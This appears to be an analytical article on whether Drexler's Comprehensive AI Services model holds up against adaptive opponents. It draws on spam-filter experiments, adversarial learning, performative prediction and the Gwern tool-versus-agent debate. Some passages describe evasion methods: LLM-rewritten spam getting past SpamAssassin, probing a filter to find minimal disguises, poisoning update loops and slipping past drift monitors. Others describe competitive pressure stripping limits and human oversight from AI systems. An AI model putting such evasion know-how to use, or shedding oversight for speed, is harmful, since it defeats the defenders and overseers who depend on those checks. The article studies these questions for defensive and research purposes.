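# Adaptive opponents and changing tasks as a challenge to fixed-scope AI services

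## What the objection says and the terms it needs

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, general intelligence comes from many AI systems that each do a limited job, and some of them build further systems. No single system has to act as a general-purpose agent with its own goals. One objection to the model concerns jobs with opponents. Spammers, fraudsters, malware authors and enemy armies change what they do once they learn how a system works, so a system that used to work against them may fail.

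Suppose a mail provider installs a spam filter on Monday and it catches nearly all the junk. The senders notice their messages aren't arriving, try new wordings until some get through, and then send everything in that style. By Friday the junk is back in people's inboxes, even though the filter hasn't changed.

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment close to this. Josten and Weis ran SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, in its default settings on a public collection of 2,399 spam emails and kept only the messages it caught. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, rephrase each message to sound less aggressive while preserving its links, and ran the new versions through the unchanged filter. The filter let through 9.4% of them with the original headers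 (the technical lines about an email's sender and route) and 73.7% with the headers stripped to a minimum. Replacing only single spam-like words with milder ones got at most 0.4% through, so the senders in this experiment needed to rewrite whole sentences, which cost about 0.17 cents a message.

The larger figure needs care. It rests on only 137 messages, because the filter without full headers had already missed 91% of the collection before any rewriting. Josten and Weis also concede that the age of the emails, almost twenty years, may explain part of the result. The direction is still believable, and it fits what attackers do in practice. In Columbia Engineering's description of a study of real malicious email by two universities and the security company Barracuda Networks, the study's lead author says that attackers use AI mainly to improve the quality of their messages and much less to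 change their strategies. Rewording the same scheme is enough to make a filter that has learned the old wording less reliable.

### Services and general agents

Drexler takes the word "service" from software engineering, where it means a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The service's limits matter most for the argument. An AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The spam filter clearly fits this definition, because it classifies a message and is then finished until the next one arrives. A service's specification consists of what its builders want from it, the inputs and actions they permit it, and the limits they set.

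CAIS allows for agents. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler used the word for self-driving cars, which plan and act, and treated them as products that carry out bounded tasks. He denies that anyone needs an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent in the usual sense, meaning a single system that contains all the abilities, modifies itself and pursues goals in the world at large. He argues that the collection of services could do whatever such an agent could do for its owner, because it can build any service that is missing. He applies this to contested work too. The report's examples of what AI systems might do for people include computer security, military strategy and disarming an opponent, and Drexler writes that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents". The objection from adaptive opponents is that such competition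 does in itself call for them. Other critics have attacked the model on different grounds, for instance by arguing that a single integrated system would perform better.

### Drift, and drift with somebody behind it

What happened to the filter is an example of what machine learning researchers call concept drift, a change over time in the data a trained model receives that makes its learned rule less accurate. Most drift involves no malice. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) lists seasons, changed demand and ageing sensors as typical causes. A task is nonstationary if its inputs or right answers change over time, whether or not an opponent causes the change.

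Let *x* be a message, *y* its correct label (spam or wanted) and *P₀(x, y)* the distribution of messages and labels in the training data. Training produces a rule *f* that does well under *P₀*. Drift means that the distribution at some later time *t*, *Pₜ(x, y)*, differs from *P₀(x, y)*. The accuracy the builders originally measured for *f* is then a poor guide to its accuracy at time *t*.

*P* can change for reasons unrelated to *f*. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a detector that tries to tell whether an AI coding agent or a human programmer wrote a commit, a recorded change to a program's source code. One clue was an "Initial plan" line in messages from the coding assistant Copilot. The share of its messages with that line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and then recovered, which can be explained without an opponent. The detector's performance also fell and recovered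 over the test periods, even without retraining. Performance can recover this way under natural drift, but an opponent who has found a gap in a filter has every reason to keep using it.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks by which to tell the opponent's kind of drift from the ordinary kind:

- Only the malicious class changes. Wanted mail looks as it did before, while *Pₜ(x | spam)* moves.
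- The change depends on the deployed classifier. The opponent learns about *f* first, so a different *f* would have produced a different drift.
- The change aims at defeating the classifier, and it matters only where it lowers the classifier's performance.

They also describe how such drift comes about. The opponent starts as an ordinary user, submits test samples and sees how the system classifies them. It then models a larger batch of attacks on the samples that pass. Accuracy drops, and if the defender notices and retrains, the opponent has a new classifier to probe. The opponent also tries to hide the change from any monitor meant to detect it, so methods that assume drift is never adversarial can miss it. But because the drift depends on *f*, whoever designs *f* has some influence over how the opponent can adapt next.

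Much of the literature groups both kinds of change together. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026), for example, treats the evolution of spam and phishing as concept drift in general. The difference matters here because a service can cope with one kind and fail at the other. *REPLICANT* (2026) compared ways of maintaining malware detectors over three years and found that adapting to drift and resisting an attacker were "largely orthogonal". No earlier method improved both, although the paper's own combined method did.

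### The premises

With these terms in hand, the objection runs as follows.

1. A party that gains by defeating a service watches how the service behaves and changes its own conduct in response, and this changes the task.
2. The service keeps the specification that its builders gave it.
3. So the service does its task worse as time passes.
4. Against an opponent that keeps adapting, only something that also keeps adapting can keep up.
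5. Whatever keeps adapting in this way is a goal-directed agent: a system that selects actions for their effects on the world and would select differently if those effects changed.

If all of this is true, people who want to win contested tasks will have to use agents, and CAIS fails as an account of those tasks, which include some of the most important ones.

There is little doubt that opponents adapt, but the objection uses two vague words, "fixed" and "something." A specification can be fixed in one sense but not in others, and the "something" that has to keep adapting need not be the service itself.

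### Three senses of "fixed"

A trained model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it does with an input, can be fixed. Drexler uses "fixed" in this sense when he says that each released version of an AI system can be "a fixed, stable software object". The filter's weights went out of date between Monday and Friday because they reflect how spam used to read.

A service can also have a fixed objective. For the filter it is "stop unwanted mail and deliver the rest", and those words describe Friday's job as well as Monday's. An engineer who retrains the filter on Friday night alters its weights and has no need to alter its objective. (What users regard as unwanted may shift over the years, but then their own complaints and corrections supply the new answers.)

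Lastly, a service can have a fixed range of permitted inputs and actions. The filter may read a message and its headers, score it, and deliver it or set it aside. It is not allowed to open a bank account to see who collects the money. Retraining doesn't change this range either, which is usually harmless.

Sometimes an adaptive opponent forces the defender to collect new kinds of data and redesign the system. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss attacks in which the opponent knows so much about the training data that it can imitate harmless samples perfectly. Attacks and ordinary use then look identical in the features the classifier reads, so no choice of weights can separate them. Josten and Weis's experiment hints at the same need on a small scale, since the filter did far better against reworded text when it could use headers as well as the text.

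The decay that the objection describes is primarily that the service's weights become outdated. This doesn't imply that the service needs a new objective or wider powers, and without one of those, it is hard to see why retraining a spam filter would produce anything other than an updated spam filter. The objection is stronger when an opponent can act outside the range the service is permitted to handle, because someone must then decide whether to widen that range, and an agent with open-ended permissions would not need to wait for the decision.

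### The model, the loop and the people in charge

The word "something" in the premise about keeping up is similarly ambiguous, because a service in use involves at least three levels and adaptation can happen at any of them.

The deployed model is the trained system that handles the cases, which here is the filter that scores each message. The update loop is the outer process, run by people or machines, that monitors the deployed model, finds its failures, changes it and redeploys it. People, and the rules they have made, govern the loop. These rules, which engineers call change control, specify who may alter a deployed system, within what limits, after which tests, and how a change can be reversed.

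Drexler makes a closely related distinction in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does well. He says the development process, the learning system and the trained agent differ in how they work and in what each is implicitly for. He also lists monitoring, assessing users' feedback, upgrading and testing among the tasks that AI can take over, so an update loop in his model may end up involving very few people. In a spam filter's update loop, reports of missed spam from a hundred thousand mailboxes go to one training process, which does all the learning and sends a new version of the filter back to every mailbox.

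Defenders can also change a model without retraining it. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tracks how well tools detect harmful code over time in npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Models trained on 2021 data performed worse once attackers moved away from that year's patterns. One tool, GuardDog, recovered to a detection rate of 91.42% because its maintainers had updated its hand-written rules. Defenders can also attack their own system to find failures before an opponent does, a practice known as red-teaming.

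An opponent can attack the loop as well as the model. A loop that learns from incoming data will also learn from data an opponent plants. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject samples that look like a real new trend, so that the adaptation goes wrong or stops working. The monitoring step can also fail, as Hinder and colleagues show by constructing data streams that drift without setting off commonly used drift detectors. Both results are evidence against the idea that running a loop faster and with less supervision is enough to protect it from opponents.

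Distinguishing a filter from the loop that updates it changes what is in dispute. Defenders of services have to claim only that the filter and its loop together will keep working, not that today's filter will still work in a year without updates. The objector can reply that the loop already contains the agent.

### Parity and tempo

The fair standard for a service with its update loop is parity, which means that the updated service loses no more to an opponent than an autonomous agent with the same resources would. Requiring perfection would be unfair, because an agent would sometimes lose too. The resources that must be the same are computing power, data and access. If an agent wins because its owner lets it read everyone's bank records, the win shows how useful the records are but little about the value of agency.

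Parity is also different from recovery. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors of the domain names that malware generates by algorithm to contact its operators. Models trained on recent data had low error rates at first but degraded rapidly within a year or two, so the paper concludes that yearly retraining brings short-lived gains at best. The result does not settle the question of parity, because the study included no agent for comparison and a weekly retraining loop might have done much better.

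A loop's tempo is the time one side takes to complete a full cycle of noticing, deciding, changing and deploying, and it depends partly on how often the loop runs. As a simplified example, suppose spammers need *a* days after each update to find a wording that works, and the defender then needs *d* days to put a new filter in place. If every update closes the gap completely and the spammers then start afresh, the gap is open *d / (a + d)* of the time. With *a* = 2 and *d* = 7, that is 78%, and cutting *d* to one day reduces it to 33%. Real opponents do not wait for an update before they begin the next search, so these figures understate how much of the time the gap is open.

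An autonomous agent in the filter's place would also have a *d*. If most of the seven days are spent waiting for users to report spam, the agent has to wait too and gains little. If most are spent on meetings, tests and signatures, an agent that skips them is faster, but its owner gives up those safeguards for the speed. Drexler grants that the advantage of faster reactions in markets and on battlefields can push people to hand tactical control to AI systems, though he thinks strategic decisions leave time for human choice.

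The evidence therefore has to answer two questions. The first is whether updating at a pace real organisations can manage restores parity with opponents who adapt to each update. The second is whether the updater is itself a goal-directed agent when an update loop does keep pace.

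## The dispute between Drexler and his critics

Drexler's report has no chapter on adaptive opponents, so readers have to assemble its answer from arguments he makes for other purposes, mostly about how people could build and control very capable AI. His critics seldom consider opponents such as spammers or enemy armies. Most argue that agents are generally more efficient than services, which could be true even if opponents made no difference. A few write about a party that is trying to win, and their arguments bear more directly on the objection.

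### Learning away from the contest

Drexler separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he already performs well. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems. Software routinely separates the two. A system can act without learning or learn without acting, and it can pass on what it has learned as a download. A spam filter, for example, is separate from the loop that updates it.

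A fixed system can also vary its behavior. A chess program whose weights never change during a game still responds differently to different positions, but it can't learn from a lost game before the next one starts unless somebody updates it.

Critics have objected that the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while in use, and that a trained system with an external memory can do some of this without changing its weights. Drexler doesn't deny that people could build such systems, but he calls learning from experience "optional" for AI. A system may need to learn during a contest, however, if its opponent adapts and the contest will end before the next version arrives.

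Drexler's main example in arguing for centralised learning is self-driving cars. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time a single car would need, and each car's share of the training cost falls in the same proportion. The centre can also test a new version before any car runs it. Drexler adds that if developers promptly correct the cause of a new error, any particular car has at most a 1/*N* chance of encountering that error, and in the ideal case only one car ever does.

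That bound assumes that nobody spreads errors on purpose. This holds for a fallen tree that confuses one car, but an opponent who has found a gap will use it on as many copies as possible before the fix arrives. If the opponent reaches *r* of the *N* copies an hour and the repair takes *d* hours, each copy's chance of being hit is roughly *rd/N*, up to a maximum of 1. With 100,000 mailboxes, 1,000 attacks an hour and a 24-hour repair, that chance is 24%, compared with 0.001% in the ideal case. Central learning still beats a filter that learns from one mailbox alone, but it has no such advantage over an agent that reads the same 100,000 mailboxes, which is the comparison that parity requires.

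### Hired attackers and human overseers

CAIS can also use some services to challenge the work of others. Developers of complex systems already compare rival proposals, commission independent reviews and set a red team to attack what a blue team defends. These checks depend on attackers and reviewers who are independent of the builders, and Drexler thinks a collection of separate services naturally provides that independence. He contrasts this with an argument that several superintelligent general agents might converge on the same knowledge and objectives, so that none could check another.

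A good red team finds new kinds of spam before spammers send them to the mail provider's users. How often that works depends on how closely the red team resembles the real opponent. If the red team's specification covers only the wording of messages, it won't discover that a fraudster can bribe an employee. Making the testers independent of the builders doesn't fix this, because both may overlook the same attacks.

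Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in such a loop: participation, guidance and monitoring. Someone who must approve each new version of the filter participates in the loop and can slow it down. Someone who decides how much wanted mail the filter may lose guides the loop, and someone who watches the complaints and can order a return to the old version monitors it. Guidance and monitoring don't have to slow the loop down.

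This argument would answer much of the worry about tempo if it applied to spam filters, but Drexler makes it only for basic AI research, meaning algorithms, training methods and development tools, whose products need not touch the outside world directly. He sets aside applications that directly affect people, which he says raise other concerns, and many of which call for extensive human involvement. A loop that updates a live spam filter is such an application. People can guide and monitor it from outside, but a bad update may discard thousands of wanted messages before anyone reacts, whereas a bad research result can be checked before it affects anyone.

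### The case that agents win

The fullest argument against Drexler's position is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern that predates Drexler's report. Gwern compares "tool AIs", which compute answers for people to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves and choose what to learn from. He expects agent AIs to be better at both acting and learning.

The argument about action relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for a share *h* of the time a trading decision takes, infinitely fast software can speed up the whole decision by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, *h* is one half, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as before. Removing the overseer carries its own risk, and the essay cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an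 example of how losses can mount before people work out what has gone wrong.

Gwern expects markets and military uses to penalise systems that lack agency, and sees signs that operational pressure is leading the human overseers of American drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny. A more instructive example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. According to the essay, from around 2007 wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. People then contributed mainly by preparing the program's openings.

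That last detail fits Drexler's account rather well. Humans no longer had a role during the game but still helped prepare for it, much as people in CAIS direct development while the deployed system does the work.

The argument about learning begins with the fact that a system can need far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. To find a cut-off point on a line to within an error of *ε*, a system needs on the order of 1/*ε* randomly picked examples. If it chooses each example, it can ask about the middle of the remaining range every time and needs on the order of log(1/*ε*). For an error of 1%, that is about seven examples instead of about a hundred, ignoring constants. Gwern adds that data from competent people has large gaps, because they avoid the worst mistakes, and that a competitive setting soon exposes those gaps. The Go program AlphaGo began by predicting human moves and became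 superhuman only by playing against itself.

This is a good argument against a service that nobody updates, but a much weaker one against a service with an update loop. AlphaGo faced its adapting opponent during training, and a trained network can play without learning any further. Similarly, a filter's update loop can choose informative examples and pay for attacks while the filter keeps classifying mail. Drexler and Gwern both cite 2016 work by Zoph and Le that used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern treats it as evidence that agency helps in designing AI, while Drexler sees another bounded service in automated research. They also have different systems in mind, since a tool AI in Gwern's sense takes no actions, while Drexler's services may drive cars.

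Gwern also argues, more briefly, that an agent should never do worse than a tool because it can always decline to act, provided it has enough data to learn when to hold back. An opponent can interfere with that learning, for instance by planting situations in which acting looks profitable but isn't.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) gives the opposite advice, that people should lead tasks with adaptive opponents and AI should support them. It lists "adversarial co-evolution" among five properties that make computer-based tasks resist reliable automation. In such a task, intelligent parties keep adapting to exploit the system's behaviour, so every solution changes the problem and the arms race never settles. Li argues that retraining on attacks already seen cannot prevent new kinds. The history of advanced chess is some evidence against Li's advice, but the comparison is limited because chess has fixed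 rules and Li's hardest tasks combine at least three of the five properties.

Li's opening example of a task that AI handles well is spam classification, but Li later uses spam detection on a hobbyists' forum to illustrate adversarial co-evolution. Both descriptions can be right if a filter needs constant updates and works well when it receives them. An adaptive opponent alone would then not put a task beyond a service's abilities. Li's point about new attacks doesn't count against parity either, since some of those attacks would also surprise an agent or a human analyst.

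### Strong services and weak ones

Another criticism of CAIS is that builders will struggle to make powerful services safe, but will also struggle to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a single agent. This argument concerns efficiency in general rather than adaptive opponents, and it depends on whether people can break large tasks into pieces that separate services can do.

The model's defenders reply that human control need not slow things down much if AI advisers do most of the thinking and a person only checks the result. Critics answer that the AI would then resemble a chief executive, with the humans as a board of directors whose only real power is to stop it. Even if that is true, boards have considerable control over chief executives, and more than anyone would have over a hostile superintelligence.

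Drexler's defence is weaker on performance. Even a sympathetic reader may expect a system trained on a whole task at once to beat a structured collection of parts, given enough data and computing power, because this has already happened in computer vision and language processing. Services may also improve more slowly than an agent with long-term goals, since the agent has its own reasons to become more capable, while services improve only as fast as cautious people direct.

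Adaptive opponents make the problem of combining services more pressing. When an opponent changes its method, someone has to work out which services the new defence needs and how to connect them. A single system that already has all the abilities can skip part of that work. The connections between services also give opponents more places to attack. But a defender can replace one broken service and leave the others alone, which is harder inside a single network. Nobody in the exchange presented measurements showing which effect is larger.

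Drexler moved some way towards his critics in 2023, when he reconsidered his report after the arrival of large language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He granted that this weakened his argument that general agents would be harder to build, though not decisively, and he thought people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more valuable than equally capable systems of focused agents. He did not revisit the report's chapters on strategic competition and on defence against hostile agents.

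### Time to prepare

In those chapters, Drexler makes the claim that provoked the most direct argument about opponents. He holds that the world could coexist with superintelligent agents that do not share human values, provided it prepares. Very capable services would come first, and people would use them to design defences, with red teams attacking in simulations that favour the attackers. People would then deploy security and surveillance systems with far more resources than any attacker. Drexler describes this preparation as "unopposed" and argues that an agent that appeared later would find little to exploit.

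It isn't clear why there would be an unopposed period. Once services are good enough to build these defences, somebody could use them to design an agent, or assemble one out of them. Drexler argues that services can come before agents, which is weaker than saying that they will come much earlier. Elsewhere, he expects people to build AGI unless others actively prevent it.

One defence of Drexler's view is that such an agent would be little more capable than the services around it, so its owner would gain no quick victory. But if so, ordinary policing should be enough, and it is hard to see why he asks for special preparation. A better reply is that current training methods produce systems that optimise over limited periods, and nobody quite knows how to turn them into agents with long-term goals. This gives a reason to expect some delay, but no estimate of how long it would last.

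The order in which services arrive also matters. Many protective services seem to need broad judgement about people and institutions, while a harmful service may only need to solve a narrow technical problem. If so, attackers could get the services they need first and would be adapting to the defences while defenders were still building them.

Some defences don't decay in this way. Drexler points out that practical operating systems can come with mathematical proofs of their security, citing the seL4 kernel. An attacker can't defeat a proven property by adapting, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Drexler calls such guarantees "unhackable", which is too strong for a whole organisation, because a proof about a kernel doesn't stop a clerk from giving away a password. Still, the objection that an unchanged service gets worse with time is false for whatever the proof covers.

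Another doubt about Drexler's plan is that policing provided as a service might be less effective than policing by agents. This is only an assertion so far, and CAIS already allows agents to do bounded police work. The doubt would be stronger if police had to pursue offences nobody had listed, and extend their own powers to do so, in order to be effective, though many people would not want such a police force however effective it was.

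### Fast tactics and slow strategy

If services lose because they wait for people, there should be cases in which the wait is unacceptable. High-speed trading and military AI are better candidates than curing cancer, because a rival gains from the delay. With cancer, most patients' representatives would probably accept some delay while people checked the plan for dangerous steps.

Drexler grants that speed favours AI control in such cases and that those who do without it may suffer losses. This does little harm to the case for CAIS, because a program that trades within set limits until the market closes is a bounded service. A program told to make as much money as possible by any means is not bounded in this way, and Drexler names "money-maximizers" among the highly adaptive agents that pose "particularly difficult problems". He admits that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe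 agents. Competition could therefore move a firm from the first kind of program to the second in small steps, each removing a limit that had cost it money.

Drexler argues for leaving strategy to people not only because there is time for them to decide, but also because the stakes are higher and the criteria are less clear. A system that could make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options and let people choose. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

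The difficulty comes when an opponent changes strategy as fast as tactics. Drexler expects surprises that demand superhumanly fast strategic rethinking to be rare, especially once leaders have very good AI advice. But the opponent may have the same advice, and then the frequency of such surprises depends partly on the opponent. Suppose a leader needs *h* hours to choose a new strategy and the opponent changes its own every *s* hours. If *s* is larger than *h*, the leader's strategy is out of date for *h/s* of the time. A leader who needs four hours would have an outdated strategy about 2% of the time against an opponent who changes weekly, and 67% of the time against one who changes every six hours.

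Drexler offers two ways to keep people in charge under such pressure. A leader could scan a menu of good options and make a quick gut choice, or could approve in advance a strategy that allows great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. The gut choice formally preserves the leader's authority, but a leader with seconds to decide and no way to check the options is close to the rubber stamp that Gwern describes. Advance approval works well for events that planners have foreseen, such as a nuclear attack, but an adaptive opponent looks for events they haven't foreseen. If the approval is broad enough to cover those too, the leader has handed over most of the strategy.

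Many strategic changes are slow for everyone, which supports Drexler's argument. An army that needs a new ally or a new factory can't get one quickly, however good its advice. But a fraud ring may need only a few days to switch from stolen cards to fake shops, and leaving choices to humans puts a defender at the greatest disadvantage against opponents that can change this quickly.

The most important decisions about updated services also fall between Drexler's two examples, guiding a missile and planning for nuclear war. Retraining a filter is slower than guiding a missile and has far lower stakes than planning for nuclear war, so people can let it run quickly and watch it from outside. Giving the filter wider permissions is closer to a strategic decision, and the opponent benefits from every day people spend on it.

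## What game theory and learning theory say about retraining against an opponent

Drexler and his critics disagree about how well an updated service would do against an adapting opponent, but neither side has calculated the answer. Game theorists and learning theorists have done so for simplified cases, mostly involving systems that classify messages or people. Their results differ because the theorists make different assumptions about what the opponent knows, how strongly it reacts and how much it remembers.

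### Anticipating the cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary that can alter only its own messages. Each alteration lowers the adversary's payoff, and each spam message that gets through raises it by a fixed amount. The adversary therefore looks for the set of changes that gets a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

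Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in a message. The total, or score, is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. As an invented example, suppose a message with the words "free" and "winner" scores 4, which means the odds that it is spam are *e*⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. The filter blocks any message that scores above 0. The spammer can choose among four changes.

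| Change | Effect on score | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "free" with "gratis" | −3 | 4 |
| Delete "winner" | −2 | 3 |
| Add "agenda" | −2 | 1 |
| Add "minutes" | −2 | 2 |

Adding "agenda" and "minutes" brings the score down to 0 at the lowest cost, which is 3. If a delivered message is worth 5, the spammer adds the words and gains 2. If it is worth only 2, the spammer leaves the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

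A filter that is given these costs can compute the disguise in advance. Suppose that in a large batch of unaltered mail, 55 spam messages and one wanted message have the original form, while one spam message and one wanted message have the form with "agenda" and "minutes". Once the spammer has changed all 55 to the second form, that form will include 56 spam messages and one wanted message. The filter therefore blocks the second form, even though half the messages with that form in the unaltered mail were wanted.

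Anticipating the adversary worked well in the experiments. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the adversary altered any messages and all 481 once it could add up to 20 words to each. Against the same attack, the anticipating filter missed 93 and blocked no wanted mail. When the adversary could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

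Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs, that the adversary knows the filter, and that the adversary doesn't expect the filter to anticipate its changes. The last assumption is the weakest. In the example above, the anticipating filter is built on the assumption that all spam will be disguised, so it would let the original message through. A spammer who realised this would stop disguising the message.

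Dalvi and colleagues found something similar when they ran the game for many rounds. Once spammers had used words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail, the filter stopped treating them that way. The spammers then dropped those words, and a round later the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. But it did not keep getting worse, and the filter that anticipated the spammers' changes outperformed the ordinary one in every round.

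### Attackers who have to find out

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assume instead that the attacker can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. The attacker starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it passes.

One of Lowd and Meek's methods starts with a legitimate message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. The attacker undoes the alterations one at a time, or replaces two of them with a single different one, and keeps each change that still gets the message past the filter. Lowd and Meek prove that when no such change remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of alterations needed to get through. The proof covers filters that add up word weights, as naive Bayes does, and assumes that every alteration counts equally.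 The attacker doesn't need to learn the whole filter, which matters because even finding out which words affect it can be computationally intractable.

They tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to choose from, the median disguise took 23 word changes against the first filter and 10 against the second. Finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 test messages for the first filter and 119,000 for the second. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, these medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 test messages.

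The filter stays the same in all those tests. Lowd and Meek ask whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful if the filter were frequently retrained, and leave the question open. Retraining would waste at least some of the attacker's work if it changed the weights that the disguise relies on, though most of the disguise would probably still work if those weights changed only slightly.

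### Randomising against known attacks

A defender can sometimes manage without updates. Suppose a filter has time to thoroughly check either the text or the links in each message, but not both, and spammers have two tricks. The table gives invented rates at which spam gets through.

| | Spammer rewords the text | Spammer disguises the link |
|---|---|---|
| Filter checks the text | 20% | 40% |
| Filter checks the links | 80% | 0% |

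If the filter always checks the text, spammers disguise their links and get 40% of their spam through. If it always checks the links, they reword the text and get 80% through. If the filter instead checks the text with probability *q* and the links otherwise, reworded spam gets through at a rate of 0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), and spam with disguised links at 0.4*q*. At *q* = 0.8 both rates are 32%, so spammers gain nothing by switching tricks. This holds even if they know *q*, as long as they can't predict which check a particular message will get.

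No agent limited to the same two checks could guarantee a better result than this filter, even though the filter never learns. If spammers reword 40% of their messages and disguise the links in the rest, 32% get through however the defender uses those checks. The objection's premise that a defender must keep adapting to keep up is therefore false when the defender knows every possible attack.

Suppose spammers invent a third trick, putting their text inside a picture, and 90% of these messages pass either check. Then 90% get through for every value of *q*, so recalculating the probabilities doesn't help. The defender needs a new check that reads pictures, which may require a wider specification.

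Real filters are also far too complicated for this calculation. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a simplified version of their game, where each change the adversary makes reduces its payoff by one unit and some changes are impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side knows. Their game also isn't purely competitive, because blocking wanted mail hurts the defender without helping the spammer. An equilibrium of such a game lacks the 80% rule's protection against every opponent.

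### When retraining settles down

Most defenders retrain on recent data rather than calculate an equilibrium. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. It covers any model whose use changes the data it has to predict. This includes strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision, as when loan applicants open or close credit lines to improve a score.

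Let *θ* be the model's weights and *D(θ)* the distribution of data that follows once people know or feel the effects of that model. Retraining chooses the next weights to minimise the average loss on *D(θ)*. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

*ε < γ/β*.

The sensitivity *ε* is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the weights. The strong convexity *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and the smoothness *β* is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when the weights or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most *εβ/γ*, so if this ratio is below 1, the models get closer together each time and converge to a single point.

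Suppose a spam filter stores one number, *θ*, its estimate of the average number of sales words in a spam message. Each retraining sets *θ* to the latest average, which minimises the average loss ½(*θ* − *z*)², where *z* is the number of sales words in a message. For this loss, *γ* and *β* both equal 1, so *ε* must be below 1. Spammers use fewer sales words when *θ* is high.

If the average responds as 12 − 0.5*θ*, then *ε* is 0.5. Starting from an estimate of 10, retraining gives 7, 8.5, 7.75 and 8.125, which approach 8. If the average instead responds as 20 − 1.5*θ*, then *ε* is 1.5. An estimate of 8 would still reproduce itself, but retraining from 10 gives 5, 12.5, 1.25 and 18.125. Since no message can have fewer than zero sales words, the estimates would end up alternating between 0 and 20.

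Retraining in small steps does not necessarily avoid this. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, found the same threshold for a method that adjusts the weights slightly at each step, using only data from the latest model.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. It is the best model for those data, but another model might have produced easier data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed problems in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a simple case, the loss is ½*θ*² − *θz* and the data respond to the model as *z* = 0.75*θ*. Retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75 each time, so it converges to 0. But each model's loss in use is −0.25*θ*², which is highest at 0. Starting from *θ* = 1, each retrained model is optimal for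 the latest data but has a higher loss in use than the model before it.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable models lie close to the best one when the data respond weakly to the model. When the response is stronger, the defender would want to search for the best model directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is much harder. The defender can check that a model is stable by retraining once, but to know that it is the best, they must know how people would respond to every other model. A loop that searches for the best model must therefore choose models partly for their effect on the opponent, whereas plain retraining only fits the latest data.

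When simple retraining fails to find a stable model, a cleverer learner may well fail too. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once *εβ/γ* exceeds 1, finding even one stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. In the worst case, any algorithm needs exponentially many retrainings, and an autonomous agent would face the same limit.

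### Learning without a model of the opponent

Online learning theory gives guarantees that hold however the data respond to the learner. In every round, the learner picks one of *N* options and the opponent assigns each option a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is its total loss minus that of the single option that turned out best.

A standard algorithm called Hedge starts each option with a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by *e*^(−*ηℓ*) whenever the option has a loss of *ℓ*. It then picks options at random in proportion to their weights. With a suitable learning rate *η*, its expected regret is at most

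√(½ *T* ln *N*).

The proof tracks the total weight. Let *L* be Hedge's expected loss and *L\** the best option's loss. The final total is at least *e*^(−*ηL\**), because the best option alone has that much weight. It is at most *N e*^(−*ηL* + *η*²*T*/8), because heavy losses shrink it. Together these give *L* − *L\** ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8, and choosing *η* to minimize the right side gives the bound. With ten filters and 10,000 messages, regret is at most about 107, or roughly 1% of messages. The bound holds even if the opponent reacts to everything Hedge has done so far, provided it can't see the current random pick.

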